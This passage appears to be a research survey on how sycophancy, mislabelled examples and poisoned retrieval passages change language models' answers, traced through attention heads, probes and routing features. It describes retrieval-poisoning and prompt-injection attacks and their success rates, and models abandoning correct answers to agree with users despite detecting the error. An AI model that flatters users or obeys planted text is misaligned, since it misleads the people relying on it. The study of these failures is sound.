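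This also raises a doubt about the comparison with GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to locate the influence of wrong labels, and that method would have missed an early trace of this kind. Wrong labels may also affect the final token's representation before the layer where accuracy starts to fall.

In the two other models that Chen and colleagues examined, the opinion also arrives before answer retrieval begins. Retrieval begins just after layer 17 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and just after layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B-it.

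### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Patching the output of one attention head at a time shows which heads are responsible. From layer 17 onwards, largely the same heads matter for the deceptive and label-swapped prompts, and the correlation between a head's effects on the two prompts is 0.85. Chen and colleagues call the strongest of these heads answer-retrieval heads. Before layer 17 the correlation is only 0.26, and a few heads, the opinion heads, have a large effect with the deceptive prompt alone.

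To find out what each group carries, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to extract information from a model's internal vectors. In the deceptive run, probes on the opinion heads could identify the option the user had named but were poor at identifying the correct one. In the plain run, they recovered little about either. Probes on the answer-retrieval heads found the correct option in the plain run and the user's option in the deceptive run. The late answer-retrieval heads thus seem to carry whatever answer the model is about to give, while the early opinion heads seem to carry only what the user said.

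Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a similar late stage when they studied persuasion in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They placed a persuasive passage before a question and identified a few heads, which they call decision heads, that copy whichever option they attend to. The passage works through shallower heads, which read its key words and redirect the decision heads' attention. In the Llama-3 model they tested, the most influential decision head is in layer 17, which is also where answer retrieval begins in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

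In Llama, a few opinion heads account for most of the effect. The sample was built so that every question produced a sycophantic answer, and patching four heads from the plain run cut the rate from 100% to 13.5%. The signal is more spread out in Mistral and Gemma, where patching ten heads left rates of 18.6% and 23.0%.

Switching off a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the user stated a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when no opinion was stated. In Mistral and Gemma, switching off any single head raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by no more than 18 points. When Chen and colleagues switched off more heads in turn, starting with those that had given the best results individually, most of Llama's sycophancy disappeared and its accuracy without a stated opinion fell only slightly.

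However, plain accuracy is a limited check on side effects. Every opinion in these prompts was wrong, so ignoring the user could only help. The experiment did not test whether a model without its opinion heads could still accept a good correction. If the heads carry what the user said regardless of whether it is true, as the probes suggest, removing them might well reduce that ability.

### A pointer to the answer

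An opinion head could carry the wrong answer itself or something more like a pointer, "the option the user named", which later heads look up. Neither would show in the logit lens. Chen and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities by patching between unrelated questions. They paired questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions without answer options, and added a user's wrong opinion to each question.

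Suppose the user in one prompt thinks Australia's capital is Sydney, and another prompt is about chemistry. If a head's output in the first prompt represents "Sydney", inserting it into the chemistry prompt should make "Sydney" more likely there. If it represents "what the user named", it should have little effect, because the chemistry prompt doesn't contain the word. Answer-retrieval heads substantially raised the probability of the answer from the other prompt. Opinion heads had about one-fifth of that effect, so they seem to carry mostly a pointer to what the user named, perhaps with a little of the content. Mistral and Gemma showed the same difference.

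A pointer of this sort should work however the user expresses the opinion, and it largely does. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for early heads in three other formats and compared the results with the original ones.

Free-form trivia questions have no letters to copy, yet the effects of individual heads correlated at 0.85 with those in the multiple-choice version. The correlation was 0.73 when the user proposed a different answer in a second turn, after the model had already given the right one. It was 0.86 in the most demanding format, where the user described the answer without using any of its words. For hydrogen, the user said that the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". In each format, eight of the ten strongest heads were also among the ten strongest in the multiple-choice version.

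The descriptions suggest that opinion heads are not simple copying heads, and a direct measurement supports this. Chen and colleagues used repeated sequences of random tokens to score each head on the two steps of induction, which are to find an earlier match and to copy what followed it. Seven heads in Llama scored highly on both steps, but none of them was among the ten strongest opinion heads. A few opinion heads in Mistral and Gemma attended as induction heads do, but none of them copied.

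This rules out the simplest version of the common-cause hypothesis, in which the circuit that repeats "Australia Sydney" also repeats the user's opinion, but it doesn't rule out every connection to label copying. A test on random tokens detects verbatim repetition. The concept-level heads that Feucht and colleagues found copy by meaning, and they can't copy random tokens either. GPT-J's false induction heads were identified differently, by their attention to the labels of examples from the same class. An opinion head could resemble either kind and still score low on the random-token test.

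### Pushback that names no answer

A user who says only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" has not named an answer. Chen and colleagues compared this with a second turn in which the user also names a wrong answer. The correlation between early heads' effects in the two cases dropped to 0.27, and only four of the ten strongest heads were the same in both.

Some of the heads specific to pushback appear to suppress the model's first answer. Replacing their output after the user's objection with their output from before it made the correct first answer more likely again, so their later output must have been making that answer less likely. Probes could still read the correct answer clearly from several of these heads after the objection. A head whose output identifies an answer and also makes it less likely is most plausibly suppressing that answer, which leaves the rest of the model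 to determine the replacement.

The evidence on pushback is thinner than the evidence on stated opinions. Pushback overturned 38.6% of eligible answers in Llama and 10.7% in Mistral, where Chen and colleagues again found a largely separate set of attention heads. In Gemma it overturned 0.8%, which left 12 usable examples, too few to analyse.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of pushback in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When challenged, Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama abandoned 51.7%. In one example, a model correctly says that *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, then apologises and reverses its answer.

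The researchers trained a probe on every attention head to distinguish replies that gave in from replies that held firm. The probes worked well on only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma, the researchers then compared the 32 heads with the best probes to the 32 with the worst. While the model wrote its second answer, the heads with the best probes attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's apology. The other group spread its attention more evenly over the conversation.

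These results are harder to interpret because some heads may score well by registering an apology that the model has already written. In the examples that Genadi and colleagues give, replies that give in open differently ("My apologies") from replies that hold firm ("I understand your doubt"). Genadi and colleagues treat the attention patterns as correlations. But steering these heads, which means adding a chosen vector to their output, made the models give in less often, so the heads have some causal role.

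It is unclear how these heads in Gemma-3-4B relate to the suppressing heads in the larger models. A head that suppresses the first answer needs information about that answer, but the Gemma-3-4B heads attended relatively little to the part of the conversation that contains it. The two kinds of head may perform different parts of one process, with some detecting the objection and others acting on the answer. Or earlier layers may already have moved the first answer to later positions, where either kind of head could read it.

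### Does the model still represent the truth?

Models that give sycophantic answers can usually pick the correct statement when tested separately. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a test of two models on 6,914 conversations in which a user assumes something false. Asked outside the conversation to choose between the false statement and its correction, both models chose the correction over 98% of the time. They did so over 95% of the time even for conversations in which they had gone along with the false assumption on the first turn.

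Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the changed answers. When a user contradicts a fact stored in a model's weights, the model may fail to retrieve the fact, or it may retrieve the fact and then overwrite it. Two papers from 2026 examined models' internals to find out which happens, and they appear to reach opposite conclusions.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers evidence that a model's internal error signal survives when a user states a wrong answer as a belief. Pandey compared two kinds of prompt. In the first, a user states a belief about a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The second asks whether a statement is true or false. For each kind, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their average output at the final token changed when the answer in the prompt was wrong instead of right. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40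 to 87% of the top heads for one kind of prompt were also top heads for the other. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds shared 13 of their top 15 heads, but only 5 when the second prompt no longer required a judgement of correctness.

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and that a sycophantic model detects the error but agrees anyway.

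These heads can't be doing the same job as opinion heads, because silencing opinion heads makes a model less sycophantic. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the heads were found. Contrasting wrong opinions with right ones picks out heads that respond to whether an opinion is true. A head that passes on the user's answer whether it is right or wrong behaves the same way in both cases, so the comparison would mostly miss it.

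There is stronger evidence that the signal exists than for what it does. Gemma-2-2B resisted most of the wrong opinions, so an average over all of them could mostly reflect prompts where it corrected the user. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the evaluation set. In that model, 25 of the 34 top heads still coincided, which suggests that a model can distinguish a false opinion from a true one while agreeing with both.

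Silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points in Qwen3-8B but raised it in Gemma. Qwen's accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so the lack of change means little. The Gemma result is also slightly puzzling, because if the heads supply the model's judgement that a statement is false, silencing them should have made Gemma worse at true-or-false questions. Either Gemma has another way to answer those questions, or the heads matter for something other than the judgement itself.

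Other checks gave mixed results. When Pandey ranked heads by patching them individually, which is closer to a causal test, 10 of the top 15 overlapped in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. In two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect on sycophancy, which Pandey attributes to redundancy in large models. But removing the corresponding direction from the whole residual stream, which backup heads can't compensate for as easily, raised sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B by 27 points.

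Llama-3.3-70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model. The overlap between the top heads changed much less, from 57 of 72 to 51. The newer post-training may have altered how the model uses the error signal more than the signal itself.

**The case that the correct answer disappears.** In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three models questions from medical licensing exams, followed by a hint that stated a third person's opinion rather than the user's, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." Using the logit lens, they found that the hinted letter stays ahead of the correct one from layer 17 onward in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B.

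Joswin and colleagues then trained probes to read the correct letter from the residual stream in runs without a hint, and applied them to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell to about 5% after that layer, below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters. They conclude that the model erases the correct answer rather than just failing to express it.

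The 5% figure suggests a less dramatic explanation, that the probe may have learned to detect the letter the model is about to output rather than the correct letter. In the relevant runs without a hint, the two letters are the same, so the probe can't tell them apart. When the model is about to output B in a hinted run, where B is always wrong, the probe would detect B, and its accuracy would fall far below chance. If the truth had vanished without being replaced, the probe should have scored near chance. Joswin and colleagues do say that the hinted answer now occupies the same subspace, but this shows that the truth was replaced in one format, not that it was lost in every format. A stronger test would be to train a new probe on the hinted runs and check whether it can still find the correct letter.

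The layers also fit this explanation. In the two models that both studies examined, the supposed erasure happens at the layer where Chen and colleagues find that answer retrieval begins, which is layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B. The answer-retrieval heads may be fetching one answer, which would look like the deletion of the other.

Joswin and colleagues also report a case that complete erasure does not easily explain. When asked about a man with untreated diabetes, Gemma-2-9B correctly reasoned step by step that his urine would be low in bicarbonate. Given a physician's hint, it repeated that reasoning but chose an option with high bicarbonate. The relevant knowledge was clearly still available, because the model had just written it down. In other cases the reasoning changed too. Qwen3-8B linked a caramel-like odour to the correct metabolic disease, but when given a hint,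 it attributed the odour to a different disease that fit the hinted answer.

Both findings can be true in their modest forms. Pandey measures whether a model distinguishes a false claim from a true one, while Joswin and colleagues measure whether the final token still encodes the letter of the correct option. A model could detect that "Sydney" is wrong without encoding "Canberra" at the final token. Some heads could also detect the error while the answer-retrieval heads write the user's choice to the output.

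The strong forms of the two claims conflict. If a model erased everything it knew about the right answer, no signal of the error should remain after the late layers, but "agrees anyway" implies that one does. The erasure claim has weaker support so far, because its main measurement can't distinguish erasing an answer from replacing it. But the causal overlap in Pandey's heads is smallest in Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both studies. The current results can't resolve the conflict, because the two studies' prompts differ in their subject, in who holds the opinion, and in whether the model has to judge a claim or pick an option.

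### One sycophancy or several

Several studies suggest that sycophancy is more than one behaviour, which complicates the comparison with label copying and retrieval poisoning. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise of the user. In a typical prompt, the user says "I believe 18-12 = 5". For each behaviour, they computed a direction in the residual stream by taking the average internal vector of examples that showed the behaviour and subtracting the average of examples that did not. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

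In Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement are almost the same in early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99. They start to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity is about 0.07. After layer 30 they become somewhat more similar again. The direction for praise stays nearly unrelated to both throughout. The early layers seem to encode agreement in general, and only later layers seem to distinguish correct agreement from incorrect agreement.

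To test whether the model uses these directions, Vennemeyer and colleagues added each one to the residual stream. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the largest side effect on true agreement or praise averaged 1.0 point. Praise separated less cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, where a 38.8-point change came with a 7.9-point side effect. Similar patterns appeared in harder tests, including conversations where the user keeps pressing a false belief.

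This bears on the dispute about truth, since a model that can separate false from true agreement must have some information about which is which. However, the unmodified model almost never agreed with a false claim in the main dataset, so the examples of false agreement seem to be mostly replies that the researchers constructed. These examples show that the model can recognise a sycophantic reply in its input, but they are weaker evidence about what it represents when it generates one itself.

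Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 scenarios involving social pressure, with system prompts that made it agree as if out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. An AI judge identified the type from the text only 57.8% of the time, while simple probes of the model's activations separated the types perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

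The probes might have separated the types perfectly just by detecting the instructions, which were different for each type. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the instructions and let the situation alone suggest the type, and probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18. They acknowledge as a limitation that the situations still differed in wording.

The three types of sycophancy depend on largely the same attention heads and share a dominant direction, even though probes can distinguish them completely. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for agreement out of warmth than for the other two types, and none was specific to seeking approval or avoiding conflict. Finding separate directions for sycophancy and label copying therefore wouldn't prove that they depend on separate heads.

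Shared attention heads don't prove a shared function. When Pandey studied agreement on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the top heads were the same as for factual claims, but their outputs pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Disabling these heads had small effects that went different ways in different models.

Sycophancy may be more unified in some models than in others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in to a user on a factual question with adopting a user's opinion on a question that has no right answer. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for the two behaviors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and a probe trained on either one worked well on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11. A Llama probe trained on factual cases scored 0.91 on new factual cases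 and 0.61 on opinions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering carried over between the two behaviors in Gemma but only weakly in Llama.

Baez and colleagues caution that their factual and opinion examples may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy. Still, both models were given the same kinds of conversation, and only one treated the factual and opinion examples as nearly the same. The common-cause hypothesis could likewise hold in one model and fail in another, so a test of it needs to measure all three behaviours in the same model, using factual claims to measure sycophancy.

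## How planted passages change the answer

A planted passage must be retrieved before it can influence the model, unlike a user's opinion or a mislabelled demonstration, which is already in the prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The search system must fetch the passage (the retrieval condition), and the passage, once in the prompt, must lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Only the generation condition bears on the common-cause hypothesis, because retrieval depends on a separate program that ranks texts by their similarity to the question before the language model reads any of them.

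Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, write the two conditions as probabilities. Multiplying them gives the chance that an attack works:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{attacker's answer} \mid \text{fetched})$$

Many poisoning studies report mainly the overall success rate of an attack, which combines how often the search system fetches the planted page with how often the model follows it once fetched. If the system fetches the page half the time and the model follows it 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. Swapping those two rates also gives 40%, even though the two models differ a lot in how easily a document misleads them. This makes overall success rates hard to compare with rates of sycophancy.

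### What the early success rates measured

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three standard datasets and chose a wrong answer for each. They planted five short texts per question in the collection that the search system used, which already held about 2.7 million texts for the Natural Questions dataset. For each question, the system passed the five most similar texts to the model. On Natural Questions, Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time, and seven other models of that period, including GPT-4, did so 88% to 97% of the time.

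The study also tested planted texts that met only one of the two conditions, to show that an attack needs both. The figures below are for PaLM 2.

| Planted texts | Natural Questions: planted share of fetched texts | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: planted share of fetched texts | HotpotQA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the question but make no false claim | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
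| Make the false claim but are not adapted to the search system | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Do both | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Texts that matched the question but contained no false claim had almost no effect, even though they filled the whole context. The planted passages therefore changed the answer because of their false claims, not because odd material disrupted the model.

The table also shows why the 97% figure is a weak measure of gullibility. With five planted texts and room for five in the prompt, 96% of what the model read came from the attacker. PaLM 2 was usually given five passages that agreed and none that disagreed, and answering "Sydney" from that evidence is a fairly reasonable mistake. When Zou and colleagues let the search system fetch more than five texts, the prompt included texts the attacker hadn't planted, and the attack's success rate fell.

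The PoisonedRAG success rate covers both questions the model could have answered from its weights and questions it could not. With no attack, the system answered 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly. The success rate has no equivalent of the neutral comparison used to define factual sycophancy.

### Attacks on newer models

Later models are still vulnerable. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack in which the false conclusion follows only when the model combines several documents. It succeeded 82 to 88% of the time against Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning and 83 to 90% against Gemini-2.0-Flash, depending on the dataset. The much older and smaller Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's answer only 46% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 88% for Gemini. *InceptionRAG* attributes this gap to small models often failing to connect the documents. If so, Llama's lower rate was due to weaker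 reasoning rather than a better ability to reject false claims.

In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, attacks through poisoned retrieval or reference material succeeded in four of five cases against GPT-5.5 and two of five against Claude Opus 4.6. Five cases are too few to rank the models, and the test concerned unsafe behaviour more than factual answers.

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, measured retrieval and generation separately for two open models, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b. They spread a false claim thinly across several passages and tested 108 combinations of dataset, search method, model and other settings. After adjusting for the other settings, the attack succeeded 8.8 percentage points more often with gpt-oss-120b than with Llama 4 Scout. Retrieval can't explain the gap, because the search runs before either model is involved.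 gpt-oss-120b also declined to answer less often, which may explain part of the gap. Retrieving a planted passage did not always change the answer, because a model could decline to answer or rely on the genuine passages.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) reports the largest drop in accuracy. The study generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles in total and asked models questions about them. Models could search and read without limit. In one condition, the first search returned a single false article at the top of its results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though several articles supported the truth and typically only one supported the falsehood. Models rarely searched further when sources disagreed, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers.

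To measure how models choose between sources, Shah and Ozgur removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four attempts. GPT-5 therefore had no reliable answer from memory for the questions that remained. The test gives little evidence about whether a false page would make GPT-5 abandon an answer it already knows, such as Canberra as Australia's capital, and more about what happens when a model stops reading too early.

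### What decides between the passage and the weights

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) isolated the generation condition by putting a document in the prompt themselves. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first without a document and then with one in which they had changed the relevant fact by a small or large amount.

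When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time, so Claude's greater resistance to false documents did not come from ignoring documents in general. This is some evidence against the idea that each model has one overall tendency to go along with its prompt. But models are probably less sure of their answers when those answers are wrong, so two models that differ in this tendency might still both defer to the document in those cases.

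All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are outdated, but the factors that affected them are still informative.

**Confidence.** Models adopted the document's answer less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own. Depending on the subject, adoption was 1 to 4.5 points lower for each 10-point rise in that probability. The effect is modest, and Wu and colleagues observed confidence rather than changing it, so the questions on which a model was confident may have differed in other ways too. But the pattern matches what the fixed-amount account of label copying, described earlier, would predict for documents.

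Wu and colleagues varied how far the false value was from the truth, and larger errors were less persuasive. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic drug olanzapine for agitation, where the reference answer was 30 mg. When given a document that listed 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the document listed 300 mg or 3 mg, it went back to 20 mg. An induction head would copy "300" as readily as "45", since it matches the surrounding pattern regardless of whether the number is sensible. Some other part of the model must therefore be comparing the document's value with what the model learned in training. This comparison isn't reliable, because GPT-4o accepted a sports record about ten times the true figure.

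How much a planted passage changes a model's answer depends on the quality of its evidence as well as on its claim. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) distorted real news stories into false claims and asked models to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 with no evidence, 1.72 with fabricated evidence from an earlier method, and 3.91 with fabricated evidence that other models had revised over several rounds. For blatant falsehoods, the revised evidence raised the rating less, from 1.19 to 2.86.

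Weak evidence for a claim slightly lowered GPT-5's rating of the claim's credibility, from 1.94 to 1.72, which is hard to explain if the model is just repeating what it reads. Human experts judged 89.5% of the revised evidence credible, so the model often accepted material that a careful reader might also accept. But rating a claim's credibility is a different task from answering a question, so these ratings don't show how often GPT-5 would have repeated the claim unprompted.

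In the *ClashEval* experiment, adding four related documents to the false one cut GPT-4o's adoption of the false answer from 58.2% to 38.3%. (The baseline differs slightly from the figure above because it comes from a separate run.) Wu and colleagues chose the extra documents for their similarity to the question, not because they contradicted the false one, so some of the drop may come from dilution rather than disagreement. Adding documents also reduced how often Claude 3 Opus followed correct ones, from 90.1% with one document to 77.8% with five.

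Agreement among passages can also help the attacker. Pereira and colleagues compared systems with one poisoned database and systems with two. Poisoning the second database raised the chance of fetching at least one planted passage by only 3.5 points but raised the attack's success by 11 points, probably because several planted passages now appeared together. The second database was a copy of the first, so this agreement was closer to repetition than to independent confirmation. A second database with no planted text lowered the attack's success by 8.4 points.

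No simple rule about agreement would protect a model, because honest sources also agree. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for influential words recurring across passages. It wrongly flagged 39% of cases in which honest passages agreed, though there were only 17 such questions.

One inequality can represent all three influences. Let $m$ be the lead, in logits, that the model's own answer has before it reads anything, and let $w_k$ be what passage $k$ adds to the false answer relative to the right one. The false answer wins when

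$$\sum_k w_k > m$$

Suppose a model favors Canberra over Sydney by $m = 3$, and each planted page adds $w_k = 2$ in Sydney's favor. With one planted page, the model still answers Canberra. With two, the total is 4 and the model answers Sydney, unless an accurate page subtracts 2. The lead $m$ is large when the model is confident. The weight $w_k$ is small for an absurd claim and may be negative for clumsy evidence.

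This sum describes only the model's behaviour. A user's opinion or a matching demonstration could enter it as another $w_k$, and the sum would be the same whether one set of components produced every term or each kind of text had its own set. The sum also assumes that the model reads every passage, but the agents in Shah and Ozgur's test often did not.

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave small models prompts that stated a false capital, such as London for Poland. They found that some attention heads promoted the capital learned in pretraining and others promoted the one in the prompt. Strengthening or weakening a single head's output could change how often a model used the false capital.

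*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar task in which the model fills in one missing word. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, two sets of heads add opposing signals directly to the scores of the factual and counterfactual words. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) called the two kinds memory heads and context heads. They found both kinds in later layers, and pruning one kind shifted the model towards the other source.

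Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many of the most influential heads contribute to both memory and context. If a distinct set of context heads carried planted facts to the output, that would suit the common-cause hypothesis well, because researchers could check whether the same heads carried opinions and wrong labels.

A single attention head can pass on both a remembered answer and a planted one, because its output is a weighted sum over earlier positions. Suppose a planted passage says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. By the middle of the model, the position of "Australia" may already hold information about Canberra that earlier layers retrieved from the weights, and the position of "Sydney" holds the false answer. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to "Australia" and 0.6 to "Sydney" passes on some of each. It would look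 like a context head in this prompt and like a memory head if the passage were removed.

Removing such a head to stop a model from following planted passages could therefore weaken its recall of facts. Overlap between the heads involved in poisoning and those involved in sycophancy also becomes harder to interpret, because a shared "context head" might carry remembered answers too.

### A decision head and the feature that redirects it

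When a question comes with answer options, both candidates are already in the prompt, so the model has to select one rather than retrieve it. Sun and colleagues traced this case in the most detail. In their account, the model selects an answer in three steps.

1. Heads in shallower layers read the persuasive keywords, which often include the name of the wrong answer.
2. These heads change a single number at each answer option, the routing feature, which makes one option more attractive to later heads.
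3. A decision head at the final token attends to the option with the highest value and copies it to the output.

Sun and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on NQ2, an existing benchmark of 489 factual questions. For each question, NQ2 supplies nine arguments for a wrong answer, some logical, some emotional and some based on credibility. Llama-3-8B abandoned a correct answer in 46.7% of trials, despite instructions to put accuracy above agreement with the user. Across the four models, the rate ranged from 34.0% for Gemma-3-12B to 63.4% for OLMo-2-7B.

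To find the responsible components, Sun and colleagues took runs in which an argument had changed the answer and replaced one component's output at a time with its output from a neutral run. In Llama-3, restoring one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 47.28 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the next most influential head. These averages come from 277 cases in which the model switched to the intended wrong answer by a clear margin, so they describe how persuasion works when it succeeds.

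A head's output depends on which tokens it attends to and what information it takes from them. To separate the two, Sun and colleagues restored only the head's attention pattern and left everything else as it was in the persuaded run. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.10 points, about nine-tenths of the effect of restoring the whole output. The argument had therefore changed the answer mainly by changing which tokens the head attended to.

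The head's outputs form four clusters, one for each option letter, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from one cluster to another. The option tokens already carry this letter code before the head reads them, and the head passes it on almost unchanged.

The routing feature explains what draws the head's attention. An attention score normally depends on many dimensions of the two vectors being compared. Sun and colleagues found that a one-dimensional approximation reproduced the scores well enough to predict which option the head would favour:

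$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q^\top x_q)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k^\top x_j)$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the final token, $x_j$ is the stream at option $j$, $W_{QK}$ is the matrix that compares them, and $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions. The first two factors are the same for every option and their product is positive, so the ranking depends only on the last factor, the routing feature. In an invented example, if this feature is 1.2 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney, the head copies Canberra's letter. If an argument for Sydney raises Sydney's value to 1.5, the head copies Sydney's letter. When the researchers changed this feature directly, the model more often chose the option they had boosted, while changes in random directions had very little effect.

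To find what sets the routing feature, they swapped attention outputs between each argument and a copy with the key names anonymised. The swaps changed both the feature and the answer, and those with the strongest effects were usually several layers before the decision head. Most of the effect on the answer disappeared when they held the decision head's attention fixed, so the earlier layers influence the answer largely through that attention.

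This route is possible because of the order of the prompt. In these models, a token can be influenced only by what comes before it, and Sun and colleagues placed the argument before the answer options, so it could influence the option tokens. An opinion placed after the options could not affect those tokens. It would have to act on later positions, as the opinion heads described earlier do when they carry a user's choice to the final token.

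### A planted instruction is not a planted fact

In this experiment, the argument was part of the user's message. The user said they would make the case for the answer they believed and that the model would surely agree. The setup is therefore closer to sycophancy than to retrieval poisoning, even though the argument was long and detailed.

Sun and colleagues ran a second test with retrieved web pages. The model saw four documents and had to choose the best source for a search query. In the manipulated version, one document ended with an instruction to prefer it over the others. The instruction changed Llama-3's choice in 58.8% of cases, and Gemma-3's and Qwen-3's in about 31%. In Llama-3, the same head in layer 17 again had the largest effect, and restoring its output raised the probability of the original choice by 32.19 points.

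This shows that text inside a retrieved page can redirect the decision head, but not that a false fact in the page does so. The manipulated document contained nothing false about the subject of the query, and the model had no stored answer to override. A model that follows an instruction inside a document treats material it should read as a command, whereas a model that answers "Sydney" because a page says so uses the page as intended but gets a wrong answer.

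Behavioural evidence also suggests that following planted instructions and accepting planted facts are separate failures. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), planted instructions succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below those for planted facts, but the comparison is rough because the competition asked people to make agents take harmful actions and counted every attempt, including poor ones.

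*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) compares several kinds of attack in one experiment on models that produce compliance documents. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions worked 30% of the time, while attacks classed as falsification worked every time. Overrides never worked on Claude Sonnet 5, and three other kinds of attack succeeded against it at most 5% of the time. Its average across all categories was still 10.7%, so some other kind of attack, presumably falsification, must have succeeded noticeably more often. If falsification attacks work by supplying false content rather than by ordering the model to write it, resisting commands gives little protection against false content.

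A fairly small experiment that would test the common-cause hypothesis is still missing. It would put a false statement in a retrieved page, with no instruction and no appeal from the user, and test whether the same shallow heads and routing feature change the answer. Multiple-choice questions would be the natural place to start, because open-ended questions have no option tokens to carry the routing feature, and Sun and colleagues do not settle whether the circuit operates on them.

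### Attention collapse

Research on false facts in retrieved passages has so far relied more on observation than on intervention. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions that require information from several documents. The model received five genuine passages in the clean condition, and planted passages replaced two of them in the poisoned condition.

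For each passage, Ren and colleagues added up the attention it received while the model wrote its answer, then divided by the passage's length. They converted the results into shares $\hat{w}_k$ that sum to one and calculated the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k \hat{w}_k \log \hat{w}_k$$

which is high when attention is spread evenly and low when a few passages get most of it. With five equal shares of 0.2, the entropy is about 1.61 using natural logarithms. If two planted passages take 0.4 each and the other three split the rest, it falls to about 1.27.

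In the poisoned condition, entropy was lower and attention was concentrated on the planted passages, a pattern Ren and colleagues call attention collapse. The model also became more confident, even though its sources conflicted. It assigned higher probabilities to the words it wrote, and its answers varied less over ten attempts.

Ren and colleagues conclude that poisoning works by hijacking attention, but their data are correlational because they didn't change the model's attention to see whether the answer would change. Attention was also concentrated when the attack failed, so concentration alone is not enough to produce the wrong answer. However, their detector, which relies on this concentration, worked better on successful attacks.

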